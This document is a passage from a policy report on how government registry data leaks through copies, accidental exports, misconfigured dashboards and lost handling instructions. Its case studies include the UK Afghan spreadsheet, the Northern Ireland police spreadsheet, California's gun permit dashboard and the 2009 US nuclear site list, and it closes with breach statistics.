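At first, only the Authority could bring a criminal case under the Aadhaar Act, so someone whose number appeared on a government website depended on the Authority to act. A 2019 amendment let individuals complain in some cases and introduced civil penalties of up to 10 million rupees for organizations that break the rules.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 goes further by requiring organizations to tell people when their data has leaked and allowing penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for poor security. The rules issued in November 2025 gave organizations 18 months to prepare for most of these duties. The government can exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order. Penalties go to the treasury rather than to the people whose data leaked.

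The same Act narrowed the Right to Information Act, so officials can more easily withhold personal information. Transparency campaigners objected that villagers would lose the lists they use to detect corruption. Withholding the lists seems the wrong lesson to draw from the four portals, where the departments could have deleted two columns and still published the names and payments.

### How the risk grows with the number of copies

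Suppose that each holder of a copy has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, and that the holders leak independently. The chance that none of n holders leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder's annual chance of a leak, p, is 2 percent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak a year among five holders is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. With twenty holders it is about 33 percent, although each is just as careful. Over ten years, five holders have a 64 percent chance of at least one leak.

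In practice, the holders' risks are not independent. Several holders may use the same software supplier or follow the same bad instruction, as when many Indian departments published the same kind of list. In the extreme case, all the holders depend on one supplier with a 2 percent chance of failing each year. The yearly chance of a leak then stays at 2 percent however many holders there are, but any leak exposes every copy. Leaks are rarer and much larger than they would be with independent holders, though the average number of leaked copies is the same. If a password stolen from one holder also opens another's system, each holder's own risk can rise above 2 percent.

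Copies may also be partial. If each holder has a random fifth of the records, the chance that at least one holder leaks records is unchanged, but the chance that a leak includes Meera's record is much smaller.

| Holders | At least one leak, independent holders | At least one leak, all relying on one supplier | Meera's record leaks, independent holders with a fifth of the records each |
|---|---|---|---|
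| 5 | 10% | 2%, and all five leak | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 2%, and all twenty leak | 8% |
| 100 | 87% | 2%, and all hundred leak | 33% |

Giving each recipient only the records it needs therefore protects Meera about as well as cutting the number of recipients by the same factor. Removing fields from the records is less reliable, because someone can combine partial copies, as with the two half-masked numbers.

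Copies of the data are easy to join in India because they all contain the same Aadhaar number. Within a week of Khaira's article, the Authority announced a partial remedy, a code that replaces the Aadhaar number in an organization's files and is different for each organization. A thief who copied two such files could not use the code to match them, but might still match them by name or phone number. Some organizations could continue to store the real number, and the code does not protect lists that people had already downloaded.

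## Files sent or published by mistake

India's welfare offices keep copies of Aadhaar numbers for years. Registry staff also export records to files for short tasks, such as counting them, checking them or sending a few to a colleague. Records leak when someone emails, posts or publishes more of a file than they meant to.

### How an export escapes

Suppose a minister asks how many vans dealers sold in each town last year. The vehicle register cannot produce that table, so an analyst downloads every van sale, including Ilse Marten's, into a spreadsheet and counts them there. The register limited which records the analyst's account could open and logged each lookup. The spreadsheet has no such controls, so anyone who receives it can read all of it and pass it on without the register's managers knowing.

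The analyst can now expose Ilse in several ways:

- The spreadsheet may still contain her address in hidden rows or on a hidden sheet behind the table of totals.
- The email may go to the wrong recipient. In 2023 the UK Ministry of Defence investigated emails that had gone to Mali's ".ml" addresses instead of the US military's ".mil" ones.
- The analyst may post the file on an unencrypted disc, which anyone who finds it can read.
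- An interactive chart of the totals may carry its source data with it onto a public website.

The minister needed only a few dozen totals, and none of these slips would have exposed Ilse if the file had contained nothing else.

In 2007, auditors asked Britain's tax authority for a sample of child benefit records. Staff instead copied the details of all 7.5 million claimants onto two compact discs and sent them by ordinary, untracked post. The discs went missing. This account comes from the Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review 2023 Final Report* (2025), which lists the loss under 2008 and mentions damage to public confidence but no misuse of the data.

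### The spreadsheet of Afghan applicants

After the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, many Afghans who had worked with British forces were trying to resettle in Britain. On February 22, 2022, a defence official emailed a spreadsheet of applicants to a trusted contact outside the government. The official had a legitimate reason to send the file and believed it held a limited set of records. According to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), the file had 33,345 lines, with the names and contact details of about 18,700 applicants and information about some of their relatives. It also named a few members of parliament, senior officers and officials connected to the applicants.

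Parliament's Defence Committee later reported that the file was at first thought to cover about 150 applicants but also contained hidden data on more than 18,500 others, according to Afghan Paper's *شکایت حقوقی قربانیان افغان نشت اطلاعات بریتانیا* (2026). Pajhwok Afghan News' *UK Defence Committee blames MoD for leak of 25,000 afghans’ data* (2026) puts the committee's total at around 25,000 Afghans. The committee's own breakdown adds up to roughly the auditors' 18,700, so the larger figure may include relatives.

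The ministry found out 18 months after the email, on August 14, 2023, when someone posted the details of ten people from the file on Facebook. The post confirms that someone had copied at least part of the data. The ministry got Facebook to remove the posts and asked the High Court for an injunction. On September 1 the court granted a *super-injunction*, a stronger order than the ministry had first requested, which banned anyone from disclosing the leak or the order itself. The court accepted the ministry's assessment that the Taliban would very probably obtain the file if the leak became widely known.

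While this order was in force, the government set up a secret resettlement scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, for people whom the leak had put at high risk and who did not qualify under other schemes. The government made offers to 1,531 applicants, and the ministry expected 7,355 people to come, including relatives. Another 16,108 people affected by the leak were already eligible for other reasons, so their resettlement did not result from the leak.

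The ministry put the cost of the secret scheme at about £850 million, of which it had spent roughly £400 million by July 2025. The National Audit Office could not confirm this because the ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately. The ministry said it had to do this to comply with the super-injunction. Its estimates are also slightly inconsistent, since 7,355 people at its figure of £128,000 each would cost about £940 million. None of these sums includes compensation, and about 1,000 people had begun legal action by mid-2026, according to Afghan Paper.

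The super-injunction made sense at first, because nobody could retrieve the file and a delay gave the government time to move people. But it lasted until July 15, 2025, and for most of that time the ministry had not told most of the people in the file, so they could not take precautions. The ICO, the data protection regulator, decided that it could not investigate independently because of the order and the secrecy of the documents, so it oversaw the ministry's internal investigation instead. It imposed no fine and noted that the ministry had policies on such risks and had been working fast because lives were in danger.

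The Defence Committee was harsher, calling the leak a "foreseeable systemic failure" and criticizing the prolonged secrecy, according to Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026). The ministry's record supports the finding of systemic failure. In September 2021, five months before the spreadsheet went out, staff sent emails that revealed Afghan applicants' addresses to one another, and the ICO later fined the ministry £350,000. The unit handling applications counted 49 breaches between 2021 and 2025, including the spreadsheet, and judged seven serious enough to report to the ICO. The published summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) calls them 49 "subsequent" breaches, which overstates how many came after the spreadsheet leak. *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time* (Rahmati,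 2026) reported another in August 2026.

### Did the leak endanger anyone?

In January 2025 the ministry commissioned Paul Rimmer to review its response. In June he concluded that the Taliban were unlikely to target someone merely for being in the file, and that the file might not have spread as widely as officials had feared. He therefore thought the secret scheme was a very large response to a "potentially limited net additional risk". The defence secretary closed the scheme, and the judge lifted the order.

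Some academics disagree and link 49 deaths to the leak, according to the summary of Tech Times' *UK MoD Afghan Data Breach* (2026). The article's headline calls the deaths "confirmed", which is a much stronger claim, because people who had worked with British forces were in danger anyway, and the Taliban could have identified them through neighbors or old employment records. Showing that the leak caused a death would take evidence that the killers had used the file, or that people in it died more often than similar Afghans who were not in it.

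Rimmer's conclusion doesn't rule out harm to some applicants. If the leak had added one in a thousand (an invented figure) to each applicant's risk of being killed, most people would call the increase small, but it would mean about 19 additional deaths among 18,700 applicants. Rimmer could therefore be right about the typical applicant even if the academics are right about some of the deaths.

### A forgotten sheet in Northern Ireland

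On August 3, 2023, someone used WhatDoTheyKnow, a public website for freedom of information requests, to ask how many officers and staff the Police Service of Northern Ireland had at each rank and grade. The answer required no names. Vickers-Pearson (2023), in *Protecting From Within*, traced what happened to the reply:

1. An employee in human resources downloaded the personnel records into a spreadsheet and built the table of totals on a separate sheet.
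2. A colleague began removing the working sheets. To reach them all, they scrolled the row of tabs to the right, which pushed the first tab out of view. After an interruption of five to ten minutes, they deleted the tabs they could see and forgot the first one. Three dots showed that another tab existed, but the colleague did not know what they meant.
3. A third employee checked the spreadsheet for quality and missed the dots too.
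4. The information office found no harm in the reply. An official there tried to copy the table into the reply letter, but the letter's formatting prevented it, so they attached the spreadsheet after tidying its fonts and colors.
5. The communications department raised no objection, and the reply went online at 2:32 p.m. on August 8.

The forgotten sheet had 32 columns of information on all 9,483 officers and staff, including their surnames, initials, ranks, departments and work locations. It stayed online for almost two and a half hours. If the official had managed to paste the table into the letter, the public would almost certainly have seen only the totals.

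Guernsey Press (2023) reported that seven employees dealt with the reply, and that five of them received it after the colleague had deleted the visible tabs. Those five employees' checks were not independent, because they all opened the same file at the same harmless table and each had reason to think that somebody else had already checked it. If the checks had been independent and each employee had had an even chance of noticing the extra sheet, all five would have missed it only about 3 percent of the time.

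A surname in Northern Ireland can suggest whether someone comes from a Catholic or Protestant family, and some officers hide their job even from relatives. The chief constable said the force was confident that dissident republicans, who reject the peace settlement, had obtained the data. More than 4,000 people contacted the force's threat assessment group. Some told the reviewers that they were too frightened to visit their families or places of worship. According to BTW Media, the ICO found widespread fear but had seen no evidence that the leak had caused physical injury.

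The financial cost is uncertain. Vickers-Pearson puts it at £24–37 million and the Cabinet Office at £174–217 million, though both cite evidence that Assistant Chief Constable Chris Todd gave to members of parliament. Litigation doesn't explain the gap, because both figures include it.

### California's gun permits

California's case is the closest of the three to a compute registry, because the records identified people who had sought or received permission to carry a controlled item and listed their addresses. In June 2022 the state's Department of Justice published an interactive dashboard of firearms statistics. The data behind its charts included the names, birth dates and street addresses of about 192,000 people who had applied for or held permits to carry concealed weapons.

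The department hired a law firm to investigate. The *Report of Investigative Findings and Recommendations* (Cohen, Michael and Wong, 2022) found that the exposure required both an excessive export and a wrong setting. The analyst who built the dashboard had downloaded far more data than the dashboard needed. Birth dates were useful for sorting permit holders by age, but none of the charts used names or street addresses. The analyst argued that taking extra data at the start was sensible in case questions came up later, but conceded that the names were never needed.

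The analyst then loaded everything into Tableau, a program for making charts. Tableau lets users block access to the source data for a whole project, for a workbook within it, or for individual sheets of a workbook. The administrators could have blocked access for the whole project, but they kept a default setting that let the analyst decide. The analyst followed informal instructions from former colleagues and blocked access at the workbook level but not at the sheet level. A visitor could therefore open a small window over a chart, click "View Data" and download the records.

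Colleagues saw five demonstrations of the dashboard, and seven officials signed the approval form. They discussed its appearance and how easy it was to use, but nobody asked about the underlying data. Names leaked because the analyst's supervisors wrongly assumed that the source data contained none, and the analyst wrongly assumed that the public could not reach it.

The dashboard went online at 12:30 p.m. on June 27. That evening a stranger warned the attorney general on Twitter that it exposed personal data. The server had also stopped working, because so many people were trying to download the data that temporary files had filled its storage. The technicians repairing it did not connect the failure to the warning, and some had not heard about the warning. The analyst and the research director tested the charts but could not find how to reach the personal data. The head of the division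 thought the warning was a hoax, partly because it used an unfamiliar abbreviation for personal data. The division head decided that replacing the data could wait until morning and had the dashboard put back online at about 9:30 p.m. with the names still in it.

By then the director knew that the names were there and wanted to replace them before the dashboard restarted. The division head also knew, but did not tell the chief deputy attorney general. About 1,399 of the roughly 1,467 full or partial downloads of the permit data came after the restart, so keeping the dashboard offline would have prevented about 95 percent of the known copying. The more widely quoted total of 2,734 downloads includes other firearms data without names.

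The investigators found one website where someone had posted the details of about 900 permit holders and applicants. The page had 71 views before the site removed it. Searches until November 2022 found no sign that the data was still spreading, but they could not have detected a copy saved on someone's computer.

The dashboard also displayed statistics on gun violence restraining orders. Another team had supplied these as totals, so the wrong setting exposed nothing confidential about the people involved. The source data behind some of the department's older dashboards had also been open to the public, but it contained no confidential personal data.

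### Why the errors kept recurring

After the loss of the child benefit discs, Gus O'Donnell, the head of the British civil service, led a review that created the role of *information asset owner*, an official responsible for a particular set of data. The role made it clearer who was to blame for a loss, but it did not stop anyone from exporting a whole database to a disc or a spreadsheet. It also weakened over time. The Cabinet Office found that the guidance on the role dated from 2013, had barely changed since and contained inconsistencies. In Northern Ireland, Vickers-Pearson found the police force's asset owners inconsistent.

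The Cabinet Office's three-week review in September 2023, meant to prevent further leaks, identified three common causes of recent ones: poorly controlled exports, emails that went to the wrong people or revealed their recipients, and hidden data in spreadsheets. Its list of incidents omits the most expensive example, the Afghan spreadsheet, which involved both a poorly controlled export and hidden data. Secrecy is probably the reason, since the court had granted the super-injunction three days before the Cabinet Office commissioned the review.

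The government did not release the review until August 2025, after Chi Onwurah, who chairs parliament's science committee, asked what it was doing about data security. By then, ministers had implemented 12 of the 14 recommendations, according to Markson's *Government warned of need to go 'further and faster'* (2025). City AM's *Government under fire as data breach review finally goes public* reports that these included stronger security classifications, new training and wider use of Microsoft's information protection tools. The information commissioner, John Edwards, had urged ministers to implement the review in full, and he welcomed further government commitments in the ICO's *Update on our work to raise data protection standards* (2025).

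Twelve out of fourteen is less progress than it sounds, because only two of the recommendations fall under technology and most of the rest concern guidance, training and who is responsible for what. A department could carry out nearly all of them and still let an employee download every record it holds. California's investigators made six recommendations with much the same emphasis, and the California Department of Justice accepted them all.

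### Removing the data or warning the person

Some remedies remove the surplus records from the file, while others depend on a person noticing them. The table shows estimates of how four of these remedies would have performed.

| Remedy | Afghan spreadsheet | Northern Ireland reply | California dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry releases only the records or totals the task needs | Would have limited the leak to about 150 applicants | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |
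| Staff convert the file to plain text before release | Would probably have removed or revealed the hidden data | Would have prevented it | No effect, because the data was not in a spreadsheet |
| Software checks for hidden or personal data | Would probably have caught it | Would probably have caught it | Would have caught it only by checking the data behind the charts |
| A second person approves the release | Little help unless that person looked for hidden data | Several people checked, and it failed | Seven people signed, and it failed |

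Releasing less data is the best safeguard because it works even when staff are tired, interrupted or new to the software. In Northern Ireland, a standard report of the number of people at each rank would have answered the request. The Cabinet Office is right that some analysis is impossible inside a database, which is why it does not want to ban exports. The Ministry of Defence did need outside help to verify applicants' identities, but it could have sent a file of the relevant applicants without everyone else's data hidden in it.

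A ban on bulk exports would also fail if it left staff with no practical way to do their work. During the pandemic, 26 staff at NHS Lanarkshire, a Scottish health authority, shared patient information more than 500 times in an unapproved WhatsApp group and accidentally added an outsider to it. A registry with such a ban has to provide an easy way to get the few records a task requires.

Conversion to plain text usually means a CSV file, which stores a single table and cannot hide any of it. The Cabinet Office recommends this format for statistics, and wants departments to stop publishing original spreadsheets in reply to information requests. Converting a file does not remove surplus data that is visible. In 2019 the Cabinet Office published a CSV file of more than 1,000 people receiving honors, including home addresses for some of them. A badly configured system put the addresses into every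 file it produced. Staff were short of time and edited the file instead of fixing the system, so the addresses came back with each new version. People accessed the file 3,872 times in under two and a half hours.

An automatic check could open each outgoing file, list its hidden sheets and rows, count the records and block anything unexpected, such as a reply that contains 9,483 rows instead of a few dozen totals. Vickers-Pearson recommended that the Northern Ireland police consider software that reads a file's contents, because their existing tool looked only at selected labels and other descriptive data. The check has to examine the version that recipients will see. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used software that hid personal details on screen but not in print, and sent one person's address to a former partner with a history of domestic violence.

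Warnings cost less, and some are worth adding. An email program can ask for confirmation when a message has more than, say, 20 outside addresses visible to every recipient, which might have stopped the ministry's mistake of September 2021. It would not have stopped the leak of the Afghan spreadsheet, because that email went to the person the sender intended.

A second person's approval could work better than it did in these cases if the approver saw something the sender had not. The approver could receive a list of every sheet and column in the file, with row counts, instead of the finished table or chart, and then approve that exact file. In California, a list of columns that included "name" and "street address" would probably have been enough to reveal the mistake.

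When a file has to be exported, the Cabinet Office prefers to protect it with a digital label that lets only listed people open, copy or forward it. Only the team in charge of the database could remove the label. This would make many misdirected emails harmless, although it would not have helped with the Afghan file if the sender had put the outside contact on the list. A label is still much safer than a printed warning, which works only if every office that handles the document understands and follows it, as the publication of a list of US nuclear sites showed in 2009.

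## Handling instructions lost between offices: the 2009 US nuclear site list

On May 7, 2009, the US government published a 266-page list of the country's civilian nuclear sites on a public website. An official in the House of Representatives had ordered the list printed after reading the warning that came with it and asking four other offices whether it could be published.

The 2009 exposure is one of the closest precedents for a leak from a compute registry, because the US government published a national list of strategic facilities that it had compiled for an international inspectorate. Most of the exposures described so far involved records about people.

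### A declaration for the inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, a country also declares related activities, such as research, uranium mining and the manufacture of key equipment. The United States has nuclear weapons and did not have to join. According to the U.S. Code, it joined to show its commitment to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress barred classified information and anything of direct national security significance from the declaration. It also required the president to send Congress a draft 60 days before the IAEA received the final version.

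The 2009 declaration was the country's first. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how three agencies gathered the entries. The Department of Energy covered its laboratories and weapons production plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covered the power plants and other sites it licenses. The Department of Commerce covered the remaining private sites, such as uranium mines, and merged all the entries into one document, which included 14 diagrams. One showed part of a building at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium, and the text gave the building and vault numbers.

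### Seven offices in three weeks

A *handling marking* is a label on a document that specifies how recipients must protect it. Nearly every page of the merged list had the IAEA's marking, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive". The US markings were almost all on the letters and messages that accompanied the list, and GAO documented that they changed as the list passed between offices.

| Hand-over in 2009 | US marking | What the recipient took it to mean | What the sender left out |
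|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and NRC to Commerce, January and March | "Official Use Only" on their contributions | Only people who need the information for their work may see it | An instruction to keep the marking on the merged list |
| Commerce to the State Department, April 17 | "Official Use Only" on the letter and disc | The same, though State's term is "Sensitive but Unclassified" | A US marking on every page |
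| State to the National Security Council, April 30 | "Sensitive but Unclassified" on the letter and in a draft message from the president | Unclassified, and Congress would not publish it | Whether Congress could print it |
| National Security Council to the White House clerks, early May | "Sensitive but Unclassified" in the message only | An unclassified document to deliver as usual | A covering letter with instructions |
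| White House clerks to the House, May 5 | The same | Unclassified, so the House could print it | A request not to print it |
| House clerk to the Government Printing Office, May 6 | The same | A routine job | Any special handling instructions |

While Commerce had the list, its staff kept the database behind a password and hand-carried a disc marked "Not For Public Release" to the State Department. Congress never received an instruction that clear. The pages lacked a US marking because the IAEA's software stamped them automatically and did not let Commerce add anything. Staff could have printed, stamped and rescanned the pages, but the agencies wanted Congress to see exactly what the IAEA would see, and they assumed that nobody would publish the list.

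The White House also delivered the list in a misleading way. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, normally sends documents that Congress must not print straight to committee staff with security clearances. It gave this one to the White House clerks, who deliver only unclassified papers. They took it to the floor of the House, where sensitive documents don't usually arrive. The House parliamentarian read the president's one-page message but not the list, and ordered both printed.

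The House's executive communications clerk had doubts. She locked the document in a safe and asked for advice:

- A colleague who had logged its arrival told her she could print it because it was unclassified.
- The director of the House Security Office told her to ask the IAEA and the White House clerks.
- An IAEA official in New York told her, correctly, that each country decides whether to publish its own declaration.
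- The White House clerks' office, as she remembered it, cited the phrase "Sensitive but Unclassified" as a reason to go ahead. White House lawyers said the office had told her only that the document was unclassified.

None of the people she asked had helped compile the list. A call to Commerce would probably have stopped the printing, since a member of its legal staff demanded the list's removal once the publication became news.

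The printing office was the last place where someone could have noticed the mistake. *Publication of House Document 111-37 on U.S. Nuclear Sites* (Ogden, 2009), the report of the office's inspector general, found that employees typed out the president's message and proofread it only for characters and format. They scanned the list itself instead of typing it, and checked little more than the page numbers. The House could send 100 to 200 jobs a day, and one employee recalled only three or four sensitive ones in ten years. House documents went online automatically after printing.

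### Twenty-six days online

Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), noticed the list on May 22 during a routine look through new publications, according to Computerworld. His newsletter, Secrecy News (2009), announced it on June 1 and linked to a copy. The next day the Commerce employee contacted the printing office, whose staff replied that only the House, as their customer, could have the list taken down. The House clerk soon telephoned to request its removal.

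By then WikiLeaks had copies, and people around the world had downloaded tens of thousands. In October GAO could still find the list on several websites. The printing office recalled the paper version and by December had about 670 of the more than 900 copies in a safe. FAS agreed to remove its online copy after a senior State Department official asked it to do so as a favor, while admitting that this would make no practical difference.

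### Why "Highly Confidential" triggered no American rule

US secrecy markings get their force from a presidential order. It defines three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, by how much a disclosure could damage national security, and requires agencies to protect documents accordingly. "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive" is the IAEA's highest level. It is based on damage to the IAEA's own interests and bars the agency's staff from releasing what a country has sent them. It has no legal significance in the United States, even though it sounds stricter than "Confidential".

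The agencies could not classify the list, because the law required its contents to be unclassified. Instead, each agency chose its own marking for sensitive unclassified information. There were more than 107 such markings and over 130 handling procedures, according to a presidential memorandum of May 2009. "Official Use Only" and "Sensitive but Unclassified" meant much the same to the agencies that used them. The House officials knew neither the phrase "Sensitive but Unclassified" nor the rules behind it, so they relied on the one word they recognized, "Unclassified".

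The president's message also stated that the information was exempt from disclosure under "section 552 of title 5". That is the Freedom of Information Act, but the message did not name it, and Ogden reports that neither the clerk nor the people she had consulted recognized the reference. Recognizing it would not have settled the matter, because the exemption lets an agency refuse a request from the public. Congress is not an agency, and nobody had made a request.

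The US agencies had counted on the IAEA to protect the list once it arrived, but the IAEA considered publication a matter for the United States.

### Shared blame and partial repairs

GAO concluded that every office involved shared some responsibility. It praised the House clerk for doing everything in her power and criticized the director of the House Security Office for not warning her against publication. The House sergeant at arms, who was responsible for that office, objected that the office had never approved the printing and had no authority to take the document from her.

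The objection about custody is fair, because the document was already in a safe. The advice was the bigger problem. According to the sergeant at arms, the Security Office taught House staff not to release documents with less familiar markings without the originating agency's consent. This was a good rule, and it should have led the clerk to Commerce. But the director thought the IAEA had originated the document, because its label was the only one on most of the pages.

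Ogden found no wrongdoing at the printing office and recommended better procedures and training, while conceding that these might not have changed the outcome, because the House appeared to have checked the request thoroughly. GAO endorsed those recommendations and made three more. Its later updates report mixed results:

- The State Department rewrote its covering letter, which now tells Congress not to print the documents, post them on any website or make them public in any other way. The pages now have both the IAEA's marking and "Official Use Only", so the software was not an insuperable obstacle.
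- The printing office added a field for sensitive work to its order forms, and customers must now state in writing how sensitive a job is.
- Commerce, Energy, State and the NRC discussed a joint agreement on markings but never completed one.
- GAO could not find out whether the White House had changed its guidance or trained its staff, and closed that recommendation as not implemented.

The two completed changes are probably the most useful, because the people who decide whether to print now see an instruction. The same hand-over can happen again, because U.S. Code's *§ 8172* (2006) still requires the president to give Congress at least 60 days' notice of the sites to be added or removed before revising the declaration.

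### Did the publication do any damage?

The first reactions were alarmed. The Washington Times (2009) quoted Senator Christopher Bond, who called the list "a virtual treasure map for terrorists". Energy Secretary Steven Chu singled out the uranium store at Y-12 as a great concern, according to PBS News Hour's *List of U.S. Nuclear Sites Mistakenly Released on Web* (2009).

By December the government was much less alarmed. Officials at Energy, Commerce and the NRC told GAO that the publication did not appear to have damaged national security. Most of the nuclear information was already public, and the agencies had checked the list several times for anything of direct military importance. Energy asked its laboratories to review their security afterwards but did not increase it anywhere. Among the operators of sites the NRC oversees, only those at the Turkey Point power plant in Florida expressed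 concern. They were worried about the spent fuel pool, but then decided that their existing precautions were sufficient.

The same officials still insisted that the list should never have appeared, because it brought so much information together. An anonymous Pentagon official had made this argument to The Washington Times in June. The argument is reasonable in principle, since a compilation saves an attacker research and may reveal sites they would have missed.

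In FAS's *GAO*, a commentary on the review, Aftergood argued that a document that does no harm when disclosed is not sensitive in any meaningful sense, so GAO should have questioned the secrecy instead of recommending stricter procedures. He also withdrew his description of the list, quoted in The New York Times, as "a one-stop shop for information on U.S. nuclear programs", which was wrong because the list left out military programs. GAO's report repeats the line and attributes it to "a security official".

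Aftergood's claim that the release caused no damage at all is stronger than GAO's evidence. GAO reported officials' opinions, and none of their agencies had formally assessed the effects of the publication. These agencies had also cleared the list beforehand, so finding damage would have meant admitting that they had missed something. A disclosure can also be risky even if no harm follows.

The security reviews are better evidence for his view than the absence of an attack. The operators guarding the uranium knew that anyone could have the list and had strong reason to add protection if it revealed a weakness, but they added none. The list therefore probably increased the danger very little.

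Some of the other objections were unrelated to attacks. NRC officials worried that foreign competitors would learn how much certain American companies produced, which is a good reason to withhold those figures but not the whole list. Energy and State officials feared that other countries would find gaps in the declaration and press for more inspections in the United States, leaving inspectors less time for countries such as Iran. One official with the rank of ambassador told FAS that other governments would report less if they saw how cursory the American declaration was, though that seems a better reason to improve the declaration than to hide it.

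Aftergood was therefore probably right about this list, but the argument does not apply to every list of facilities. The agencies had prepared this list for an international organization and left out the most dangerous details. Most of the sites were already known, and their guards and vaults protect them whether or not an attacker has the address. Publishing the locations of sites that depend on staying unnoticed could do far more damage.

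### A single marking, and who has to know it

In November 2010 a presidential order set out to replace the agencies' many labels with one, "Controlled Unclassified Information". The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) runs the program. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted 82 departments and agencies, half of which had a finished policy by the end of that fiscal year, almost four years after the deadline. Commerce, Energy and the NRC had finished theirs, but State had not. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *National Archives and Records Administration Information Security Oversight Office Performance Audit* (2024) found that ISOO had also not carried out all of its own responsibilities for the program.

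UCOR, an Energy Department contractor, did not plan to stop using most of the old "Official Use Only" rules until September 1, 2026. The next day, ISOO (2026) withdrew the expired deadlines and repeated that all federal agencies must mark such information consistently and train everyone who handles it.

Even full adoption of the order would not have covered every office in the 2009 case, because it standardizes how the executive branch handles information, and the House and the printing office belong to the legislative branch. The printing office now teaches its staff about the new marking, but it does so because of GAO's review.

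A marking refers to rules written down elsewhere, so it protects a document only if each new recipient knows those rules. Recipients who don't know them have to guess from the wording, how the document arrived or what a colleague tells them. In the House, all three suggested that printing was allowed. A plain sentence such as "Do not publish this, and call Commerce with any questions" makes sense to people who don't know the rules, though somebody still has to read it. The risk is greatest when a document goes to another government or a separate branch, as compute registry records would if they were shared with an ally or a legislature.

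## How often each failure happens and who notices

The failures described so far became known because they were large, embarrassing or both, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind happens. Regulators, governments and security companies also count breaches by cause. In their figures, the most common failure in government is a letter or email sent to the wrong person, while open databases hardly appear and unvetted technicians never appear. These differences partly reflect how often each failure happens and partly which failures people notice and report.

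### What the counts contain

Verizon's 2026 report has the most detailed figures on causes. It covers October 2024 to November 2025 and includes 3,634 incidents in public administration, 2,410 of them confirmed breaches. Errors accounted for 31 percent of those breaches. Misdelivery, or sending data to the wrong recipient on paper or electronically, made up 88 percent of the errors, and the next most common type made up 4 percent.

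Misdelivery therefore made up about 27 percent of government breaches, or roughly 660 cases. Verizon gives no separate government figure for misconfiguration or for files published by mistake, but neither can exceed 4 percent of the errors, so each accounts for at most about 30 cases, or around 1 percent of the breaches. Across all industries, though, misconfiguration is one of the three most common errors.

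Verizon also attributes 91 percent of government errors to carelessness and only 1 percent to inadequate processes. The detailed inquiries make this hard to believe. In California, for example, seven officials signed a form that had no question about the data behind the charts. ICO's *Post Office reprimanded over Horizon IT scandal victims' ‘entirely preventable’ data breach* (2025) describes a similar failure at the state-owned Post Office, which left an unredacted legal settlement with the names and home addresses of 502 people on its website for almost eight weeks in 2024. The regulator found that the Post Office lacked documented policies, quality checks and staff training. The person filling in a breach report can easily see who made the mistake, but usually needs an investigation to learn why nobody caught it.

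The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, analyzed a smaller sample of 586 publicly reported incidents in EU public bodies during 2024 (Bakatsis, 2025, *Sectorial Threat Landscape Public Administration*). Almost 64 percent were attempts to take a website offline by flooding it with traffic, which expose no data. Data breaches, which the agency defines as deliberate attacks, made up 17.4 percent, or about 102 incidents. Unintentional data exposures made up 1 percent, or about six.

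Six accidental exposures in a year is far too few to be a complete count for every public body in the EU. Bakatsis collected incidents from open sources and acknowledges that national authorities almost certainly have different numbers. Some incidents may also be in the wrong category. The report mentions "credential breaches from Dutch municipal platforms", but the headline of the news story it cites is about the city of Almere leaking residents' data through a wrong print setting. ENISA (2026) has since published a broader report on 2025, in which public administration is still the most targeted sector.

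Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, receives many more reports, from all sectors. Its *Performance overview* gives 17,431 for 2025/26, up 40 percent from 12,412 the year before. About three quarters of the reports in the first quarter of 2025 were "non-cyber", according to Slaughter and May's *You've been warned*. ThreatCluster's *Rising Data Breach Trends Highlight Cybersecurity Challenges* puts the share at 77 percent of 3,600 reports in the last quarter of that year.

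A breach is "non-cyber" if it had no clear online or technological element involving a malicious outsider. An open database that only a friendly researcher found could therefore be non-cyber, although most people would call it a computer security failure. Organizations reported 2,970 incidents in the first quarter of 2024, according to Huggins Law's *ICO Statistics on Data Security Incidents*. Data emailed to the wrong recipient was the most common type, at 18 percent, and half of the incidents involved fewer than ten people.

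The Government of Jersey listed 95 confirmed breaches and data protection violations from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 85 involved a message sent to the wrong recipient, and six involved unauthorized access.

### How the official categories fit these cases

None of these organizations sorts breaches by the mechanisms in the Swedish, Chinese, Danish and Indian cases. The table gives the closest matches.

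| Mechanism | Closest count | Why the match is rough |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor access | Third parties played a part in 36% of Verizon's government breaches | Includes attacks through flaws in a supplier's software, and leaves out access without evidence of disclosure |
| Misconfiguration | At most about 1% of Verizon's government breaches; "data exposure" was 1% of the incidents in Bakatsis | "Data exposure" also covers other accidental losses |
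| Misused lawful access | "Privilege abuse" was 18% of Verizon's government misuse breaches; "unauthorised access" was 6 of Jersey's 95 cases | Verizon counts a thief with a stolen password, as in Denmark, under hacking |
| Downstream copies | None | Each leak appears under its immediate cause, whoever held the copy |
| Misdirected or published files | Misdelivery was about 27% of Verizon's government breaches; wrong recipients were 85 of Jersey's 95 cases | Most are probably single letters or emails rather than extracts from a registry |

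The figure for third parties is the easiest to misread because it includes breaches that vetting a supplier's technicians would not have stopped. In one of Verizon's examples, Chinese state hackers breached the US Treasury by exploiting a flaw in a supplier's support software.

In government, 82 percent of the breaches Verizon classed as misuse were "data mishandling", such as storing data against the rules or sending it through an unauthorized channel. A typical case in any industry is an employee who emails files to a personal account to work from home. Verizon groups this with deliberate abuse, but it is closer to the careless exports in Northern Ireland and California than to selling an Aadhaar login.

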